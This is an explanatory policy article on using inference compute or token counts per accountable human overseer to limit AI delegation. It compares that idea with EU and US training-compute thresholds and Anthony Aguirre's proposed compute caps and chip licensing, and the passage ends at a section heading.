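# Inference compute and token counts as measures of how much AI decides

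## What a cap on compute or tokens per overseer would measure

A cap on compute or tokens per overseer would limit how much computing power AI systems may use, or how much text they may process, for each human who answers for their decisions. It is one way to limit how much work firms and governments hand over to AI. The idea draws on laws that regulate AI models by the computation used to train them. Computers routinely log computation, but hardly anyone counts decisions, so a regulator who wants fewer automated decisions might limit computation instead. How well that substitute works depends on how language models run and how much computation a decision takes.

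### Why limit delegation at all

The worry behind such a cap is that people could lose influence even if every AI system does what its operator specified. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run. Consumers have money to spend mainly because someone needs their labour. Governments rely on their citizens' taxes, and even an autocrat needs human soldiers, who can refuse an order. As machines take over this work, economies and states depend less on people, and people lose influence as a result. A firm's pricing and hiring systems might each work exactly as intended while the economy responds less and less to what people want.

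Firms would find it hard to hold back on their own. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that cede control, because AI can decide faster and anyone with enough computing power can copy it, while a human expert takes years to train. States face the same pressure from rival states. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call restrictions on AI's influence stopgaps, since the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more a firm gains by getting round it.

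They also want someone to measure the shift, for instance by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes. That fraction is close to what a regulator would want to know, but it is very hard to find out. Suppose an AI system refunds a customer. To do so, it chooses which records to open, which policy applies and how to word the reply, and an auditor could count one decision or a dozen. Most of these decisions leave no trace outside the firm.

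Computation is easier to measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that it became a popular proxy for what a model can do because people can quantify it, detect it and deny others access to it, and because only a few companies make the chips. Using finished models already generates records too. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all report how much text each request consumes, because they bill for it. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) compares tokens, the unit on those bills, to the kilowatt-hours on an electricity meter.

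### The terms and the ratio

A token is a piece of text that a language model reads or writes. It is three or four characters of English, or about three quarters of a word, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026). Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Inference compute is the computation used for inference, measured in FLOP.

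A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Many large models use only a small part of them for any one token, and the number of these active parameters determines the computation per token. DeepSeek V3 has about 37 billion active parameters out of some 700 billion, as the engineer Reiner Pope explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

In the debate on delegation, an agent is an AI system that carries out many steps and uses tools towards a goal with little human input. An accountable overseer is a named human who answers for what such a system decides. The textbook definition of "agent", which *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) quotes, is much broader. It covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, including a thermostat.

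With these terms, the per-overseer cap is a limit on a ratio:

inference compute (or tokens) in a period ÷ number of accountable overseers ≤ limit

The numerator is all the compute or tokens that an organisation's AI systems use in the period, across all models and suppliers. The denominator is the number of human overseers, included because a person's capacity for attention does not grow with AI use. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes agents that act too fast and too often for the person legally responsible for them to control, a problem that becomes acute when one person answers for many agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that an overseer may be unable to reverse what an agent has done, in which case catching the mistake later does not fix it.

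A firm above the limit can comply by running less AI or by appointing more overseers. Getting firms to appoint more overseers is part of the cap's purpose, because it ties the growth of automated work to the number of people who watch over it. But a firm that doubles its list of overseers doubles its allowance, whether or not the new ones ever look at anything, so the definition of an overseer matters as much as the number in the limit. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, offers a starting point. *The CASE Framework* (2026) summarises it as requiring oversight by people able to interpret, intervene and override, which someone responsible for 20,000 decisions a day could hardly do.

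How much one person can oversee is itself unsettled. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the limit at perhaps fewer than ten agents and wants governments to outlaw large swarms. *The CASE Framework* treats the limit as movable, with this condition for adequate oversight:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

Here V_human is the variety of situations a person can handle unaided, V_agents is the variety of behaviour the agents can produce, and G is the gain from tools such as automatic triage, summaries and rules that pass only exceptions to a human. If G can vary widely between workplaces, a single limit for every overseer will be too loose in some and too strict in others. A large G also has a drawback, because AI then does part of the monitoring, which uses tokens too.

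### No law sets such a cap

As of December 2026, no law limits compute or tokens per overseer, and nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for such a limit. The European, American and British regimes that Ansari compares consider training compute and impose no duties on inference. US legislatures have taken a different approach, and Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* records many bills with human-in-the-loop provisions since 2025. Such a provision puts a person somewhere in the process but does not by itself limit how many decisions that person handles.

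Several proposals are similar to a cap per overseer. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a hard cap on training compute and a rate limit on inference that applies to each AI system, however many people oversee it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests legal ceilings on a system's "agency level", modeled on emission standards. Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human.

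*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contains the proposal closest in form to a cap on compute or tokens per overseer. It recommends that an organisation set a maximum sustainable review load per reviewer, for each level of risk and each period. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. This cap counts reviews, which are much closer to decisions than FLOP are, and an organisation can test its reviewers by slipping known errors into the queue. But a review count covers only what the system sends to a human. Under the same recommendations, automated policy can settle low-risk, reversible actions, so a firm that wanted to look well supervised could classify more of its business that way. Compute would rise with the unreviewed decisions as well as the reviewed ones, which is the best reason to consider counting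 it.

A drawback of a per-overseer cap is that it would apply to every organisation that uses AI. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that rules on training, by contrast, let regulators deal with a few big developers and leave ordinary users alone. It also warns of abuses if governments gain the power to monitor the use of AI in fine detail.

### From compute to decisions

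One identity connects what a meter records with what the cap is for:

decisions = (compute × share spent on serving decisions) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per decision)

Dividing compute by FLOP per token gives the number of tokens, and dividing that by tokens per decision gives the number of decisions. Both steps are true by definition, so any error comes from the values used.

The share accounts for the computing power that organisations use for other things. An AI developer that spends half its compute on research has a share of at most 0.5, and a policy could change that figure directly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require AI companies to devote a set percentage of their compute to outside customers. Even customers use a good deal of inference for drafts and searches that leave the choice to a human.

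To process a token, a model passes a list of numbers through its layers, a step called a forward pass. The model multiplies one number by each active parameter and adds the product to a running total, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the same figure from matrix multiplication and puts training at 6, because training also needs a backward pass, which takes another 4.

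Suppose an overseer has an allowance of 10¹⁹ FLOP a day and the share is 1. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the allowance covers 50 million tokens. If each decision takes 50,000 tokens, counting everything the system reads and writes to reach it, the overseer answers for 1,000 decisions a day, or one every 29 seconds of an eight-hour shift. If the firm switches to a model with 5 billion active parameters, each token needs only 10¹⁰ FLOP. The same allowance then covers a billion tokens, and the overseer answers for 20,000 decisions a day, or about one every 1.5 seconds.

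A cap of 50 million tokens a day would have started from the same 1,000 decisions and stayed there:

| Active parameters | FLOP per token | Decisions a day under a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP | Decisions a day under a cap of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 × 10¹² | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 billion | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 billion | 10¹⁰ | 20,000 | 1,000 |

A compute cap, unlike a token cap, allows more tokens when the model is smaller, so it gives firms a reason to move work to small models. Because small models keep improving, each decision takes less compute, and a fixed compute cap permits more delegation every year. A token cap counts tokens from large and small models equally, so it gives firms a reason to buy the most capable model they can afford. The token cap is better for limiting the number of decisions. It is also easier to check, because bills already list token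 counts, while calculating FLOP requires the number of active parameters, which developers of closed models seldom publish.

The factor of 2 is a simplification. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, adds a term for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. This term grows with the length of the text. For a model with 60 layers and 64 attention heads of ordinary size, it is roughly 2 million FLOP for every earlier token. Over a decision of 50,000 tokens, that adds about a quarter to the computation, so the cap allows 800 decisions instead of 1,000. Text that the model has already processed takes less computation, because a provider can store the intermediate results and reuse them. An inspector also can't work out FLOP just from how long a chip is busy. Epoch AI explains that when a model writes,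 the chip spends most of its time fetching data from memory, and its arithmetic units are partly idle.

These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about tokens per decision, which affects both caps. The 50,000 in the example is an assumption, and no standard value exists to replace it. Analysts at the consultancy Bain, cited in Fortune (2026), found that tokens per query have risen as agents take on more complex tasks. The forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* calls the number of tokens per unit of useful work a little-measured variable, and suggests a benchmark between the low millions and the low tens of millions for one human workday. Tokens also differ in how much they contribute. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) contrasts an instruction token that shapes a whole response with redundant context that adds almost nothing.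 A firm under a token cap would cut the redundant context first, and so fit more decisions into the same allowance without changing its model.

Osogami considered regulating agents by inference compute and rejected it, partly because the link between inference compute and ability is poorly understood. That objection matters for preventing catastrophes from very capable agents, which is his subject, but less for limiting the volume of delegated work. Another of his objections applies fully here. It is often unclear what counts as a single run of inference, because a system can store the results of one run and use them in the next. For example, an agent might use 50,000 tokens to work out a rule for refusing refunds, which ordinary software then applies to a million customers. That averages a twentieth of a token per decision, so the agent would stay far below either a compute cap or a token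 cap.

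## Training-compute thresholds in EU and US law

A training-compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in FLOP, above which a model's developer has extra legal duties. The European Union, California and New York have such thresholds, and the US federal government had one until January 2025. Lawmakers use training compute to estimate what a model can do, which is harder to measure, rather than how many decisions it makes.

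### Where the lines are

| Law | Line | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, model evaluations, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties in application since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
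| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, plus a revenue test | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, a general-purpose model that crosses the compute threshold is only presumed to match the most advanced models and so to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can then argue that the model poses no such risk (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. It uses a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, and general-purpose models carry lighter duties,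 such as having a copyright policy. The Commission's draft guidelines had suggested 10²² for this purpose, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts (*EU Commission*, 2025).

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about their training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It did not restrict what they could train. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. At the end of 2024, no known model had crossed 10²⁶. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, records that President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

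California and New York nevertheless adopted that figure. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that California's SB 53 combines it with a revenue threshold. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York had opened registration for large developers ahead of the act's start date.

The US thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP are ten times the EU threshold of 10²⁵. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Training typically achieves 20% to 60% of that peak. At 40%, 10,000 of these chips would need about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than nine months to reach 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation would cost roughly $7 million at the lower threshold and $70 million at the higher. Meta's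 Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is well above the EU threshold but below the US ones.

### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend training compute as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply and picks out the few models worth a closer look. More computation in training lowers a model's prediction error in a regular way, a relationship called a scaling law, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler admit that each of these relationships is imprecise, which makes training compute a very crude proxy for risk. They favour it because regulators can measure it, know it in advance and check it from outside, and because developers can't easily avoid it. Inference compute only partly shares these properties.

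Measurement is the easiest part of a training-compute threshold to carry over to inference. A regulator can calculate training compute from the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the running time, or from the model's active parameters and the number of training tokens. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That hardly matters for the training thresholds, since the EU and US lines are a factor of 10 apart. Under a per-overseer cap, the same error would be the difference between a person answering for 1,000 decisions a day and 1,400. Measurement is harder still when several models run on one chip at the same time, because the chip's utilisation record doesn't show which of them did the work. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet can't see the chips at all.

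Regulators can get advance notice of training compute more easily than of inference compute. Developers plan large training runs months ahead and commit the chips shortly before the start, so a regulator can learn about a model before it exists. Inference depends on what customers ask for, and nobody knows a year's total until the year is over. A cap on inference could work without a forecast if providers stopped service at the limit, but this might interrupt agents in the middle of a task.

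Inference compute is also harder for outsiders to check than training compute. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips in one cluster, which is difficult to hide. Ord points out that providers can spread inference over many smaller sites, so monitoring the biggest data centres reveals less about it.

Avoiding a training-compute threshold has a different effect from avoiding a limit on inference compute. With a given training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, and Heim and Koessler argue that such a model is generally less risky too. A developer who stays under the threshold has therefore done roughly what the regulator wanted. But a firm can use less inference compute and still make as many decisions, by switching to a smaller model or shortening its reasoning. A cap on inference compute would also give firms a reason to adopt techniques that cut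 compute while maintaining or even improving performance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several, including pruning, which removes parts of a model, and quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely.

### A single total and a continuing flow

Training compute is also a one-off total for each model. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however many decisions the model goes on to make. Inference compute accumulates for as long as anyone uses the model.

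The point at which inference overtakes training is easy to work out. Training takes three times as much computation per token as inference, so the totals are equal once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on:

6 × parameters × training tokens = 2 × parameters × (3 × training tokens)

The published figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Its inference compute would therefore exceed its training compute after about 47 trillion inference tokens, or 940 million decisions at 50,000 tokens each. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that inference compute for a widely used system can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

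A regulator can ask Meta how much compute it used to train Llama, but nobody could supply the total for inference, because Llama is an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Even for a closed model, the developer's inference total combines the use of thousands of customers, each with their own overseers. To apply a cap per overseer, someone would have to assign every token to a customer and then add up each customer's tokens across all the models it runs.

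### Extra inference in place of training

Because the laws focus on training, a developer can stay below a threshold by training a smaller model and letting it compute for longer on each request. The model might write out its reasoning, or produce many answers and keep the best one.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate the exchange rate. Their baseline is a model with the most efficient balance of size and data for its training budget. With 10²⁴ FLOP of training, such a model uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per request, which is what a model with 50 billion active parameters needs for a single token. Their estimates are as follows:

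| Type of task | Increase in inference per request | Training compute it can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About a factor of 100 |
| Mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | A factor of 1,000 to 10,000 |

On most tasks the gains level off after that. They go further in mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check which of many answers is right. In one coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute improved performance more than a hundredfold increase in training compute did.

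Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators convert the extra inference compute into its training equivalent and add it to the total. Under this rule, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per request, a thousand times the baseline, would count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and exceed the EU threshold. They see two difficulties: so much inference may cost more than the regulation it avoids, and in mathematics and coding even models trained with 10²³ FLOP could qualify. Hundreds of those models exist, too many for a regulator to monitor.

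A cap on inference compute would encourage firms to make the same trade-off in reverse, using models with more training and less reasoning per decision. If a developer avoids a training threshold by using a thousand times the inference per decision, an allowance that covered 1,000 decisions a day would cover only one. Because each limit encourages greater use of the kind of compute the other restricts, a government that wanted both would have to set them together.

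Ord argues that the consequences of extra inference depend on where it takes place. For inference at deployment, which answers users' requests, he suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. This is more optimistic than what Pistillo and Villalobos expect for most tasks, and closer to their estimate for mathematics and coding. Using more inference per task would also slow the spread of delegation, because if each task takes 100 times the inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

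The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 but took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, according to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. Extended reasoning probably doesn't explain all of this result, because better training methods also let developers do more with less compute.

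Inference during training produces material that a model learns from. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, is an extreme case. It learned by playing against itself, and Erben and colleagues calculate that searching for each move took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from the move took 10¹¹. More than 99% of its training compute was therefore inference. Ord notes that such inference counts towards the EU threshold, so companies can't use it to stay below the threshold. He worries that a lab could secretly have a much stronger model than outsiders realise, because the EU's oversight begins only when a company puts the model on the European market.

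The distinction also matters for measuring delegation. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, and none of the compute for those games went to making decisions for anyone. A cap on all inference would still treat it the same as compute used to approve loans.

### A filter with evaluations behind it

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this criticism. Ord still wants to keep them, since models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models are still likely to be above the threshold. He would have regulators test models with as much inference as users can buy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. Ord also considers a second threshold at about 10²⁴ FLOP for models whose later training prepares them for long reasoning, but warns that this would make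 a clear rule less clear.

In 2024, the researcher Sara Hooker argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that the legal thresholds have no clear scientific basis. In their response, Erben and colleagues agree that the link between compute and ability is weakening, but argue that the threshold doesn't have to cover every dangerous model because the Commission can designate a small one individually. Heim and Koessler likewise think regulators should use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely, and then base most safety measures on tests of what a model can do.

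This is a good argument for a threshold but not for a per-overseer cap. If a threshold catches a harmless model, evaluations can show that it is harmless, and the developer has lost some time and money. A cap takes effect without any further evaluation, so an error in the proxy makes the limit itself wrong. Heim and Koessler argue that crude proxies should trigger only cheap and provisional requirements. By that principle, high inference compute per overseer would be a reason to ask a firm how many decisions its systems make and who reviews them, but a poor reason to shut the systems down.

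Caparelli Piochi proposes a rule on inference that would complement the EU threshold. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to the model, and evaluators would test for dangerous abilities at that budget. This would make assessments of a model's abilities more complete. The declared budget would still be a poor measure of how much work is delegated, because an agent can make hundreds of calls for one task and a firm can run any number of agents.

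### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Developers can also save training compute by starting from an existing model, and the laws treat this unevenly. The AI Act's Recital 111 includes fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on selected data, in the training total, along with the generation of synthetic data. A different company that does the fine-tuning takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, fixed thresholds apply instead, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

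Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested including fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1%. They chose 15% because a 14.4% increase in compute reduces a model's prediction error by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably detect. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if training the original took more than 10²⁶ operations and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ more. SB 53, which California later passed, counts a developer's own fine-tuning toward the model's total training compute.

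Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, leaves a wider gap. Pistillo and Villalobos found that neither the AI Act nor the executive order addressed it, although it can reduce the training compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about 10 times. A company could train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, keep it in-house and sell only the smaller "student". Pistillo and Villalobos propose that the rules cover the student whenever its teacher crossed the threshold. Alternatively, the threshold for distilled models could be 10 times lower, or 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU.

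Erben and colleagues would count less than that. If the teacher supplies its probabilities for each possible next token while the student trains, they count the compute used to produce those probabilities but not the compute used to train the teacher. They also exclude text that the teacher wrote in advance, because any other model could learn from it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with Recital 111, which lists synthetic data among the things to count. Under their approach, a student trained on such text would appear to have taken little compute, however much went into training its teacher.

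### Counting compute and moving the line

Erben and colleagues' proposals for the Joint Research Centre are expert advice and don't represent the Commission's position. They would count every computation that changes the final model's parameters and any that produces training material specific to that model, but not abandoned experiments. Each developer would report two estimates, one based on its chips and one on the model's size and training data, and the regulator would use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). Developers would not need detailed records of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) covers both estimation methods. Erben and colleagues exclude inference by a model's users because they see the threshold as a rule for developers.

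They also recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold annually, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. The increase is hard to predict, and their forecasts of the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

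Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold rather than raise it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that algorithmic progress in language models has the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, so models below a fixed threshold become steadily more capable. Erben and colleagues accept this increase in capability because they want the threshold to track frontier models and other rules to cover smaller ones.

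A per-overseer cap wouldn't have to keep up with a growing frontier, because human attention doesn't grow fourfold a year. A regulator would still have to lower a compute cap whenever models needed less compute per token, and raise it whenever decisions began to take more tokens. The regulator could base the first adjustment on published prices and model sizes, at least for open-weight models, but the second would require regular measurements of tokens per decision in ordinary firms.

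## Anthony Aguirre's proposed limit on running compute

EU and US laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but they don't limit how much anyone runs a finished model. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard limits on the compute used to train and run AI. No more than 10²⁷ FLOP could go into any AI output, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Companies would report their figures for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, at first as quarterly estimates and eventually as cryptographic proofs attached to each output.

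Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence, AI more capable than whole groups of top human experts, because he thinks nobody could control it. Under his licensing scheme, companies may not train or deploy a system above either the training or the running limit until countries agree to lift the cap. When he wrote, nobody had trained a model with as much as 10²⁷ FLOP. An earlier version of the essay, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), left the final figures open but used stricter limits as examples, 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for running. He estimated that a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 needed 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person does. The running limit he proposed in 2025, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, is 10,000 times his earlier example.

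Interest in hard limits has grown since then. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that limits on how smart a language model may be were a main topic of conversation at The Curve, an October 2026 conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders. Like Aguirre's proposal, that debate concerns what a model can do, not how much work people hand to it.

### What counts towards the limits

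The accounting rules, in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, start from what Aguirre calls the compute causal graph. The graph for an output contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. If an AI system refuses a loan, the graph includes the inference that produced the refusal, the training of the model, the preparation of its training data, and the work of any other model whose output the system read. If that other model relied on a third, the third model's work counts too. The count stops only where a human has significantly changed the input. When it is unclear whether a computation should count, it is included.

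Three quantities follow from the graph:

- Training Compute is all the computation in the causal graph of a neural network.
- Output Compute is all the computation in the causal graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed to it.
- Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs.

The limit of 10²⁷ FLOP applies to Output Compute, and the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to the Inference Compute Rate.

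Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If it refuses the loan after 50,000 tokens, the inference adds 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a billionth of the total. For ordinary decisions, the limit on Output Compute is therefore effectively a limit on training compute. A regulator also couldn't measure how much a firm delegates by adding up its Output Compute over a year, because the sum would include the same training once for every decision. The rate avoids this problem because it covers only the computation between one output and the next. If the refusal takes ten seconds, the rate is 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 1/25,000 of the limit.

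Inference adds much to Output Compute only when an agent keeps working from its own earlier outputs. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, such an agent would use 10²⁷ FLOP in just under four months. If a human made a significant change to its input, the accumulated inference would no longer count, leaving mainly the training compute. But the appendixes don't define "significant". The allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP is also enough for a model with 100 billion active parameters to make 100 billion decisions of 50,000 tokens each. An agent that starts afresh with each customer would not accumulate inference from one customer to the next.

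Under Aguirre's rule, a distilled model's training compute includes its teacher's. If the teacher took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student another 10²⁴, the student counts as a model of 5.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A student distilled from two teachers of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP each would be illegal, although each teacher is below the limit. A fine-tuned model's total likewise includes the compute of the original model. Trial models don't count if a human chose to discard them. Erben and colleagues, by contrast, would leave out the teacher's training when counting a distilled model's compute.

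The same logic makes the total hard to establish. Developers train on text from the web, some of which AI systems wrote. Under a strict reading, the causal graph includes the training of every model that wrote a page in the training data, unless a human substantially reworked that page. Few developers could trace all of that training. Aguirre wants a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to write the detailed rules.

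Whatever the standards body decides about this, distillation would let a firm make more decisions under the rate limit, because the rate doesn't include the computation used to train the teacher model.

### A licence in the chip

Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the chips themselves. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, would grant permission for a set amount of training or inference, which it could measure in time, FLOP or possibly tokens. Once the chip had used that amount, it would need new permission to continue. If the amounts were small, the chip would need renewed permission almost continuously, and the governor could switch off a model by withholding it. The chip could also require signatures from several governors, so that no single company or government controls it. In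 Aguirre's example, regular permission would be compulsory for connected clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s.

Such a licence suits a per-overseer cap better than Aguirre's speed limit does, because it can permit a fixed quantity of work. With the earlier example's allowance of 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, one overseer's licence would run a single H100 at peak speed for less than three hours. A hospital with its own chips could load one licence per overseer each morning. In a cloud data centre, one chip may serve many customers at once, so the provider's software would have to divide the total between them. Licences measured in tokens would also depend on that software, because the chip only performs arithmetic.

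Experts disagree about how soon this could work. Aguirre believes current chips have the hardware features needed for a first version. He points out that Apple can lock stolen devices remotely and that IBM sells server capacity it unlocks on demand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think owners could probably get round today's security features, and expect chips that can withstand a capable state to take another two to five years. They also cite an estimate that less secure but possibly workable versions could be ready within months. Those versions might be enough to enforce a cap on delegation within one country, where the likely cheats are firms trying to save on staff.

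### What the rate limit allows

Scher and colleagues put the speed of an H100 at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, the precision Aguirre also uses as his standard. The limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s therefore equals roughly 100,000 of these chips at peak speed. Together they would perform 8.64 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. A model with 100 billion active parameters could process up to 43 trillion tokens with that compute, or make some 860 million decisions at 50,000 tokens each. If one person can answer for 1,000 decisions a day, this single system would need about 860,000 overseers.

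The figure is a ceiling, because chips rarely reach peak speed when they generate text. At a tenth of peak speed, 100,000 chips would make 86 million decisions a day. If the regulator counts the operations that the chips actually perform, the operator could then add chips until it reached the ceiling. But the appendixes also allow a simpler approximation, the total speed of the cluster. If that means the chips' rated speed, the operator would have to stop at 100,000 chips.

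The number of decisions also depends on how much computation each one takes. Aguirre estimates that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in 2024, used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question in ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. Competent people solve such a puzzle in 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would need about 10²⁰ FLOP/s to match their speed.

| Task | FLOP per decision | Maximum decisions a day at 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
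|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI puzzle, o3 | 10²¹ to 10²² | 860 to 8,600 |
| 50,000 tokens, 100 billion active parameters | 10¹⁶ | 860 million |
| 50,000 tokens, 5 billion active parameters | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 17 billion |

The same limit thus allows one system to solve puzzles at about the pace of one person, or to make two decisions a day about each person on Earth. This range is acceptable for Aguirre's purpose, because he is worried about a system that thinks much harder or faster than people can, and a speed limit restricts such a system whether it spends its computation on one hard problem or on millions of easy ones. But the limit would hardly restrict how much anyone delegates to AI.

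### From one system to one overseer

Aguirre's rate limit applies to each AI system, by which he means connected neural networks and the software around them. He doesn't limit the number of systems. A bank could run one system for mortgages and another for credit cards, each with its own limit, and every other bank could do the same. A company near the limit would care a great deal about where one system ends and the next begins, but very few companies have the 100,000 or so H100s needed to reach it.

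A per-overseer cap would need a different unit, because a limit in FLOP/s restricts how fast a system works, while an overseer's workload depends on how many decisions accumulate over a day or a week. The regulator would have to add up an organisation's inference over a period and divide it by the number of overseers, which isn't in Aguirre's formulas. The limit would also have to be much lower. An allowance of 10¹⁹ FLOP a day averages about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly 1/860,000 of Aguirre's limit.

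Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would also have to be removed. A company running just below it would report nothing, but if its system had 100 billion active parameters, it could make up to 8.6 million decisions a day.

Aguirre addresses human involvement through liability instead. He would make companies strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm without proof of fault, if they create or operate AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable. A company could avoid this by showing that its system is "passive", with little ability to carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement. This would give developers a reason to keep people in charge. But the stricter liability covers those who create and host models and exempts end users, so a bank that uses an agent to refuse loans would have no direct reason to employ more overseers.

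### Two proposals that leave inference free or require more of it

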